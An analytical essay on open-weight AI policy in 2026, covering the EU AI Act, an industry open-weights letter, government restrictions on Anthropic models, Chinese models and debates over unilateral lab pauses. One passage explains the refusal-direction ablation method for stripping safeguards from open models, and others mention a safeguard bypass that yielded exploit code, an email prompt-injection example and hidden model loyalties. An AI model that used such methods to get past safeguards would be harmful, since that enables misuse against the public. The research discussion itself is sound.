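The investors behind Leading the Future wanted lighter rules for every AI company, open or closed. Another coalition makes the narrower demand that governments let people publish model weights. In 2023 it consisted mostly of volunteer research groups and software charities. By August 2026 it also included the largest maker of AI chips and the three largest American cloud companies.

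### What Europe exempted

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the EU's AI Act, which exempted most open-source components but not "foundation models", the large models that people adapt to many tasks. Six organisations replied in July with a joint paper, "Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act". They were Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, and the think tank Open Future. They wanted lawmakers to confirm that volunteers who post a component in a public repository do not take on the duties of a company selling a product. They also asked for room to test research systems in real conditions, and for duties on foundation models that small developers could meet.

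That autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, after lobbying by Mistral, a French start-up that published its models' weights. Negotiators reached a deal in December. Less than three months later, Mistral launched its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. A company can sincerely defend open models and still stop publishing its own once they become valuable, as OpenAI had done.

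The final Act contains two exemptions. One covers AI systems, meaning finished products, released under a free and open-source licence. The Act does not apply to them unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so the Act applies to it despite its free licence.

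The other exemption covers general-purpose models, and removes some of the developer's duties but not all:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
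| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Not required | Required |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold and DeepSeek's V3 is below it, although the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. The open-source exemption is therefore most useful for models some way behind the frontier.

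Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires very large users to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so ordinary fine-tuning does not count.

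The Act does not prohibit publishing weights, but the developer of an open model with systemic risk has to reduce dangers that may appear only after other people have modified the model. SB 1047 raised the same problem, and the Act does not specify how to solve it.

### Howard's essay and Mozilla's statement

The European paper was mainly about what small developers could afford. In the same month, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the free teaching organisation fast.ai, made a more political case in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". He was responding to researchers, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models.

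Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee what people will do with it, so a rule demanding such a guarantee amounts to a ban on publishing. Only a few companies and governments would then have the complete model. Their staff could retrain it and use it without filters, while everyone else had a restricted service. If AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, this access would give insiders enormous power over the rest of society, and other people would try to steal the models or take over the companies that had them. By "dislightenment" Howard meant undoing the Enlightenment, which spread education, science and the vote to people whom the elites of the time had not trusted with them. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development alone.

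The argument is clever because its main premise, that AI is dangerous, comes from the other side. The more dangerous AI is, the more a licence is worth to whoever holds it. The historical comparison is weak because people who learn to read or gain the vote still need to persuade others before they can change much, but someone with an engineered virus does not. Howard's remedy also has the same problem as Barkley and Chinault's, since a law against harmful uses can be enforced only after somebody has broken it.

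Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness" on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. More than 70 people signed at first, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The statement acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said they can abuse proprietary ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

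The signatories admitted that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. They were united by opposition to a rule that would make openness impossible, and the 2026 coalition had much the same basis. But Mozilla's statement asked for open research and public accountability as well as open models. The 2026 letter is mostly about weights, which a company can publish while keeping its training data and methods secret.

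For a time the coalition seemed to have won in Washington. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict them yet. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models.

### Restricted models and Kimi K3, April to July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was less clear.

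Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next restriction, which came from the government. On 9 June the company released one model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public, with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with fewer. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

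The government did not publish its order, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the probable legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used this power to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before used it against all foreigners.

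The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, but the government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

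Fable 5's customers lost access because of what other people did, while anyone running a downloaded model would have noticed nothing. A decentralist can take this as a good reason to prefer open weights, but someone who worries about misuse can take it as a reason to prefer closed models, because if the flaw had been as serious as the government feared, somebody could have stopped people from exploiting it within hours. The case also shows how informal the power to restrict a model can be. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

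In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes its debut as a shock to Silicon Valley. American officials suspected that Moonshot had used distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation takes much less computing power than teaching a model the same skills from scratch. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the US government accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property.

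On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying and said American companies might have to disclose their use of Chinese models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models.

### The letter of 24 July

"Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on 24 July 2026. It asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defended distillation as a normal technique and called for narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

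Press reports give very different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. Microsoft and its partners released the letter with 25 names. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that day that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among them. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. That article was published at 17:03 on Saturday in Beijing, or 2:03 a.m. in San Francisco, so OpenAI must have signed within hours of the launch, most likely on Friday evening in California. Google joined over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft announced more than 270 the next day.

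Even among the first 25 signatories, some were connected. One was the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator set up in 2025, and both firms also signed under their own names. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", pointed out the duplication.

According to Axios, Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Amodei accepted the letter's claims that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because the people likely to attack a power grid or make a virus are not legitimate American businesses. He worried most about an authoritarian government having a powerful model, which it might train in secret and give only to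 its army and police.

Anthropic therefore proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release. Decentralists have different reasons to object to each. Chip controls give one government a say over who can build AI. Limits on distillation protect the companies that already have the strongest models, although those companies paid to develop what others copy. Tests are easier to accept, but Amodei says they would work only if China took part, and somebody would have to decide which models pass.

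### Five reasons to defend open weights

The signatories share a demand, but their reasons differ and sometimes conflict.

Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have long argued that knowledge grows faster when people share it. The 2026 open-weights letter compares open weights to open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Huxiu objects that the comparison is misleading, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. People can test closed models as well as open ones.

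Having the weights allows better tests. Researchers can look inside the model, keep an old version to repeat an experiment, and work without the developer watching or cutting off their access. Such research has produced important safety findings, including some that make open models look worse.

Competition matters most to start-ups and their investors. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has publicly recommended Chinese models to cut costs, according to Slashdot. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a Chinese model from Moonshot. If Washington cut such companies off from Chinese models, many would have to buy from the closed laboratories, which could then raise their prices.

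The argument about national advantage is in the letter's title. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, estimated in November 2025 that the United States and China each had about 20 laboratories releasing good open models, but that many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) examines how China's open models strengthen its industries. People who argue from national advantage want America to have more power over AI than China does, which is a different goal from preventing anyone from having that much power.

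Freedom from control is the reason closest to the cypherpunks' own. Later signatories included Coinbase; the payments company Block; Venice, which sells private access to AI; and Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which train models over the internet. Most of them would object to any government shutting off a model, including the American one. Buterin has expressed sympathy for China's open-weight laboratories.

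Finally, some signatories sell what people need to run a model. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Cloud companies also gain, since they can rent out computers to run models they did not have to develop. This may be why Microsoft and Amazon could sign while also investing in closed laboratories. These companies would want open models to spread even if the models did nothing to disperse power, though that does not make the letter's arguments wrong.

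OpenAI's signature cost it little, because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

A ban limited to Chinese models would probably divide the coalition. Companies that want American models to win might welcome the ban if it came with subsidies, but start-ups that rely on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen would lose their cheapest option. A law requiring every developer to publish its weights would also divide the coalition, because OpenAI and Google would oppose it. The letter proposes neither measure and does not mention China.

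### The House report on Chinese models

In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two months later the Republican chairmen of two House committees released the results of a seven-month investigation.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think the models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They quote Chinese researchers who describe a strategy of cheap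 exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

The investigators obtained concrete evidence of how American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, and estimated that replacing one would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

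These facts weaken the comparison with Huawei. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server, whereas Washington could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. The companies depend on China for the next version rather than the one they already have, though that is still a real dependence if models go out of date within months. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models from foreigners.

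A model could also contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, such as the secret loyalties that Forethought warned about. Running the model locally would not remove this behaviour, although having the weights makes it easier to search for. The published part of the investigation has stronger evidence that this could happen than that it has happened, and some of the evidence is in a classified annex.

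The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open models that can compete with them (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Both the coalition and its critics can find something to like in this. The chairmen accept one of the letter's main points, that businesses need open models. But they also recommend, under the heading "Know What Is Running", tracking where people use Chinese models. Careful tracking could be useful for security, but it is also what someone who runs a model at home to avoid being watched would fear.

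### Evidence on the risks

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones mostly fall between four and seven months. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House Select Committee on China, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That figure compares countries, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models.

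Hacking allows a more direct comparison. In September an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete software exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The American standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in such areas. A five-month lag is not very different from a six-month one, though, and the bigger change is in what an attacker can do with a model that far behind.

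The gap matters because a restriction on closed models can protect people for roughly that long. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had about five months to find and repair the most serious flaws in their software before a comparable model became available to everyone. That is enough time to fix many programs, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. If a future model could help someone design a virus, five months would be far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

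There are also signs that attackers already use open models. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. It is unclear from this case how much the model contributed, or whether the attacker could have succeeded with a closed one.

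The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assessed systems from seven leading Chinese developers in June and found that the systems could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. CNAS also says that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The same figure appeared in a US government evaluation of September 2025, which tested whether hidden text could hijack an agent. For example, an assistant reading someone's email might find a message telling it to send the owner's passwords to a stranger. The figure is more than a year old. Because the American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, it is also better evidence of DeepSeek taking less care than of open weights causing the problem.

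A user with the weights can, however, remove a model's safeguards against misuse. A 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues showed a simple way to do this. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a direction, *r*, strongly associated with refusing. If *r* is scaled to length one, replacing each activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* removes the part of *x* that points along *r*. In all 13 open models they tested, this largely stopped the model from refusing while leaving most of its other abilities intact. A user can make the change permanent by editing the weights, without further training.

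Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to do this to Zhipu's model. A safety test of an open model in its original form therefore shows little about what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI's test of a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss is more informative.

A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, since training a model to refuse requests leaves that knowledge in place. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models resisted later attempts to teach them this material, through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. However, the filtered models could still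 use dangerous information if someone included it in the request. Filtering may also work less well for hacking, because attacking a program takes much the same skills as writing or repairing one.

Anthropic mentions another possibility, "modular training strategies" that it has studied with the company AE Studio. If any of these methods can work on frontier models, the choice between safety and open weights would become less stark. So far, there is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards do not survive modification, and only weak evidence that the better ones would survive a well-funded attacker.

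### Who owns the machines

Even if open weights were safe, they might not disperse much power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2023, and in a later version in *Nature*, that "open" AI still depends on resources that a few companies control. Developers need data centres, chips, huge amounts of data and people to label it. They also use programming tools created by large companies, such as Meta's PyTorch. When outsiders improve an open model, the company that published it can build the improvements into its own products.

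The largest open models are too big for most people to run at home. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even if each parameter needs only half a byte, about sixteen times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Users have to rent or buy more powerful computers. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing for their models, but running them still required such hardware.

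Supporters of open weights can answer that renting a computer leaves people freer than renting a model. If a cloud company raises its prices or closes an account, the customer can take the same model elsewhere, which is impossible with Claude or ChatGPT. Dozens of competing hosting companies signed the July letter. Smaller models can also run on laptops and are good enough for many private purposes. The objection is stronger for frontier models, and stronger still for chips, since most of those hosts buy from the same supplier.

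It is also unclear who will pay to train the next open model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and publishes the weights. Its rivals can run the model without paying for the training, so they can charge little more than the cost of the computers. The developer cannot match their price and recover its investment. If no private company can make money this way, governments may end up paying, and the state could become the provider of a technology that was supposed to free people from central control. There is some evidence of this in China, where the House Homeland Security Committee says leading developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

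Open models can also be funded without state money. Companies that compete elsewhere share the cost of the Linux operating system because they all need it. Nvidia can afford to give models away if they help it sell chips, and OpenAI can publish weaker models while it sells stronger ones. A developer can also charge its largest commercial users. But each arrangement gives somebody influence over what people get for free. A chip company will favour models that need its chips, and a laboratory that sells its best model has a reason to keep the free one weaker.

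The July letter comes closest to answering the objection when it asks policymakers to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers. Public clusters such as California's planned CalCompute could let universities train models that no company would pay for, although a state agency would decide who could use the clusters. The letter does not commit its signatories, who own much of the world's AI computing power, to sharing any of it.

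## Buterin against Scott Alexander on a safety-minded lab's lead, November 2026

Scott Alexander's fallback plan works only if careful companies keep their lead, and a company gives up much of its lead when it publishes a model's weights. When Buterin attacked the plan, he brought the decentralists' fears into a dispute that had begun among people who mostly worry about misalignment.

### Stopping alone

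Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in his essay "Against SURA". According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes, SURA's supporters want companies that take misalignment seriously to stop building more powerful AI even if their rivals carry on. They want these companies' employees to resign, including those who work on safety, and they want any country that recognises the danger to ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for the others. Alexander objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

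Alexander does not object to pausing as such. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one character proposes that America and China together slow the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. The other keeps answering as if the proposal were for America to stop alone.

"Plan A" is Alexander's name for working towards a global pause, and "Plan C" covers what happens without one. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so a large part of humanity's chance of survival comes from Plan C. Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and ways to detect cheating, while Plan C needs AI companies full of people who worry about misalignment. If those people resign, the people who worry least will build the most powerful systems.

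In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Decker (2026) makes an economic argument for the same conclusion. Monitoring a model closely during training, or delaying when something looks risky, costs money. A company can afford this only if it has a lead and some market power, and if the leaders paused, less careful companies would catch up. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Decentralists, however, see the market power that Decker relies on for safety as a danger.

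### Buterin's objection

In Buterin's summary of Plan C, careful companies race to widen their lead and agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin's objection is partly moral and draws on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which Buterin says shaped his philosophy. It rests on the principle that people should treat each other in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. One of those essays distinguishes "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for people who are right, from "symmetric" ones, which work equally well for anybody. Logical argument is asymmetric because true claims are easier to support with evidence, while violence is symmetric. Buterin says that Plan C is "not a beautiful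 weapon", presumably because chips and good engineers help a careless company as much as a careful one.

Companies also cannot all follow Plan C at once, because two rivals cannot each be two months ahead of the other. Each would see the other's attempt to get ahead as the danger that justified its own. EconoTimes reports that Buterin expects this to produce confrontation and an arms race. He also doubts that companies would keep their safety promises under intense competition, or that rivals would cooperate after one had pulled ahead.

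Buterin quotes a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's "block size war" of 2015 to 2017 to show how people with good intentions can end up in such a conflict. One side wanted bigger blocks of transactions so that the network could handle more payments. The other feared that ordinary people could then no longer afford to check the ledger themselves. The podcast calls this a tragedy in which two things that are both right collide. But the Bitcoin dispute ended with two separate networks that people could choose between, whereas nobody could opt out of a world with a superintelligent AI. This difference strengthens both Buterin's case for seeking wide agreement first and Alexander's case against letting a reckless company win.

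Buterin believes that AI thinkers around San Francisco have moved from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" outlook. They used to look for rules that people with very different beliefs could live under, and now they ask which group should win. Under Plan C, corporate leaders and officials of one or two countries could decide for everyone else. EconoTimes reports Buterin's fear that, even if they were generous, a national scheme for sharing AI's wealth would mainly benefit that nation's citizens. Most people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to anything.

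He puts only "medium confidence" in his argument, and says that anyone more confident about where AI is going is crazy.

### Did he describe Plan C fairly?

Buterin's four steps summarize the plan reasonably well and include its least selfish part, the joint pause. His claim that Plan C is functionally the same as a nationalist race is less fair, because Alexander, unlike a nationalist who wants to win, would rather cancel the race.

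Alexander made this complaint in the reply that Pace quotes. He repeated that he wanted a global pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, and accepted that the companies might fail to agree. He rejected the idea that, if they did, people should press the better side to surrender.

He offered four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both parties lie constantly. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but would not want a single country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

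The comparison with Ukraine is a fairly good answer to Buterin's moral test. If everyone offered peace and fought only after an attack, there would be no wars. The rule has a weakness when applied to AI, because a company that profits from racing has a reason to decide early that the talks have failed.

EconoTimes describes Plan C as a scheme in which one company would halt its rivals' work around the world. Buterin's four steps include no such halt. The careful companies have a deadline because the less careful ones keep working.

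This points to a gap in Plan C, since a reckless company could still release a dangerous AI a week after the safe one. The safe AI might protect people well enough, but if defence is that strong, Buterin can argue that spreading AI widely would be fairly safe too. If defence is weaker, someone has to stop the reckless company. A government could do so lawfully, which would amount to a late version of Plan A. Or the careful companies could use their AI to do it themselves, which is the kind of power Buterin fears.

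In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is heading for something like the latter. CA23 believes the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and will then pause to spend its lead on alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend. CA23 expects it to then gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to end the danger for good. CA23 infers this plan from Anthropic's behaviour, and the company has not announced it.

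### Critics who want a pause

Pace objects that joining the better side in Alexander's comparisons does not mean building the thing everyone fears. In one of Pace's own comparisons, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A second group is arming to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it as well. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because it considers its staff more upstanding than its competitor's. Spreading power would not help in either case, since more militias or more doomsday devices would make things worse.

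Alexander could answer with a calculation. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 40 per cent if a reckless one does. Suppose also that governments have a 30 per cent chance of stopping everyone if the careful companies quit the race, but 10 per cent if they stay and win. Leaving aside the dangers of a pause, the total risk is 28 per cent if they quit (0.7 × 40) and 18 per cent if they race (0.9 × 20). But if the careful company's own risk is 35 per cent, racing gives 31.5 per cent and quitting is better. These figures are all invented, and nobody has measured how much a company's good intentions reduce the risk.

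Mowshowitz is closer to Alexander than the title of his critique suggests. He agrees that a global pause would be best and that people should prepare for its failure, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks pushing for a pause and preparing for its failure mostly support each other. He thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm clearly help a campaign for a pause, and that a reasonable version of SURA may even improve the odds under Plan C. He also argues that racing uses up time that everyone needs. Although he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), building something that might kill everyone also seems to him wrong in itself.

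Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complains in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company stop work on more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products. If no other company followed, it would start training again. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

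### What Buterin would do instead

Buterin's alternatives extend d/acc, his programme of defensive technology without central control. EconoTimes lists them as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Buterin sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers". Their models reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people the tools to defend themselves. Under Plan C, that advantage gives safety researchers time to work.

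Buterin also considers what he would do if he kept the same ethics but worried more about superintelligence and open weights. His proposal for "split model weights", reported in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), would suit such a person. If parts of the weights were held in different jurisdictions, no government or company could run the model alone.

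Engineers could do this in several ways. One is to divide up the layers that a language model passes text through in sequence. If a model had 90 layers, institutions in three countries could hold 30 each. Every request would have to pass through all three, so any of them could stop the model by refusing to take part. If a signal took 80 milliseconds to travel between each pair of sites, every new token would spend 240 milliseconds in transit, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take at least four minutes. The delay would be a nuisance for chatting but tolerable for long research tasks, because the model could work on many answers at once.

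The harder problem is that whoever trained the model once had all the weights and could have kept a copy. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the training, or the participants would have to train the model in separate parts from the start, as Pluralis did with a much smaller model. One participant could also blackmail the others by refusing to cooperate, as with Buterin's soft pause. Splitting one model also would not restrain a reckless company that keeps its own model whole.

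### Two cautious labs and a reckless one

Suppose A and B are cautious labs, both 12 months away from an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and C is a reckless lab six months behind them. A six-month gap is realistic, since it falls within the British estimate, cited by Hedlin, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

| Approach | What the labs would do | What must be true for it to work |
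|---|---|---|
| Global pause (Plan A) | All three stop | Governments can detect cheating and make C comply |
| SURA | A and B stop now, and their staff warn the public | The warnings get C stopped within 18 months |
| Irving's conditional pause | A stops, and starts again if the others do not follow | A can tell what the others are doing and resumes before losing its lead |
| Plan C | A and B race for a year, pause together, and release a safe AI just before C catches up | A and B trust each other, six months is enough for alignment, and the safe AI can cope with C's |
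| Buterin's alternatives | A and B share defensive tools and put their strongest model under joint international control | Defences are ready in time, even if C refuses all oversight |

If C's speed does not change, it reaches the dangerous point after 18 months under both SURA and Plan C. Under SURA, people have all 18 months to campaign for a halt, but safety researchers have only today's models to study. Under Plan C, A and B race for 12 months and then have six months to study the dangerous AI. Plan C is therefore better if the most important safety research needs the most powerful model, and SURA is better if that model might escape or fall into the wrong hands while A and B study it. SURA looks worst in month 18, when C has a dangerous AI and no careful lab has one to match it.

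But C's speed would probably change. It can learn from A's and B's products, so it might slow down if they stopped and speed up if they raced. Its own AI will also help with its research. If C worked twice as fast after A and B paused, their six months would shrink to three. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than one month.

Plan C also depends on what A and B believe about each other. Suppose each lab values a joint pause at 10, racing while the other pauses at 6, a race between them at 4, and pausing while the other races at 0. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 2*q*, so A should pause only if *q* is above one half. Both labs prefer a joint pause, but if each thinks the other has a 40 per cent chance of keeping its word, both will race. Buterin's worry about mistrust therefore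 applies even if both labs are sincere. Alexander could reply that this is a reason to find better ways to check that labs have paused, which a global pause would need anyway.

Irving's proposal could build trust, because A would show its willingness to pause by going first. If A paused for two months and nobody followed, it would lose a third of its lead over C. Irving also doubts Alexander's assumption that a conditional promise is always easier to get than a simple decision to stop. To keep the promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do.

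Buterin's approach would narrow the lead if A and B also published capable models, because C could download them. Publishing them is worthwhile only if defenders gain more than C does, which is more likely with software than with engineered viruses. Without a way to make C stop, his approach depends heavily on defence being easier than attack. Plan C also depends on this from the day A and B release their AI, unless they or a government can stop C.

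### The antitrust suit

A joint pause by A and B would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which American antitrust law usually forbids. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

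Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust case cannot rest on companies behaving alike without facts that suggest an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so campaigning for Plan A is fairly safe. A company that stops by itself, as SURA's supporters want, has not made an agreement with anyone. Irving's version carries a little more risk, because regulators have sometimes objected when a company publicly invited its rivals to hold back with it.

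The private pause in Plan C is the most exposed to an antitrust challenge, and good motives would be a weak defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as a justification for the society's ban on competitive bidding.

The distinction between motive and effect also matters in the argument over regulatory capture. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers people who think the companies' warnings are a scheme to shut out competitors. He points out that many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.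 This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a pause agreed by sincere people could still leave two companies in charge of the most powerful AI.

Amodei has meanwhile pursued legislation and unilateral action, neither of which needs a private deal. In an essay that Mowshowitz covered on 3 December, he set out five elements he wants in AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for talks between companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

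The pacing agreement that Scott Wiener and other state legislators proposed would face the same problem. A state can protect a private agreement from federal antitrust law only if it clearly authorises and actively supervises the agreement, and a request from a few legislators does neither. Supervision would also answer part of Buterin's objection, because A and B would no longer decide alone when the pause began, who could join it and when it ended.
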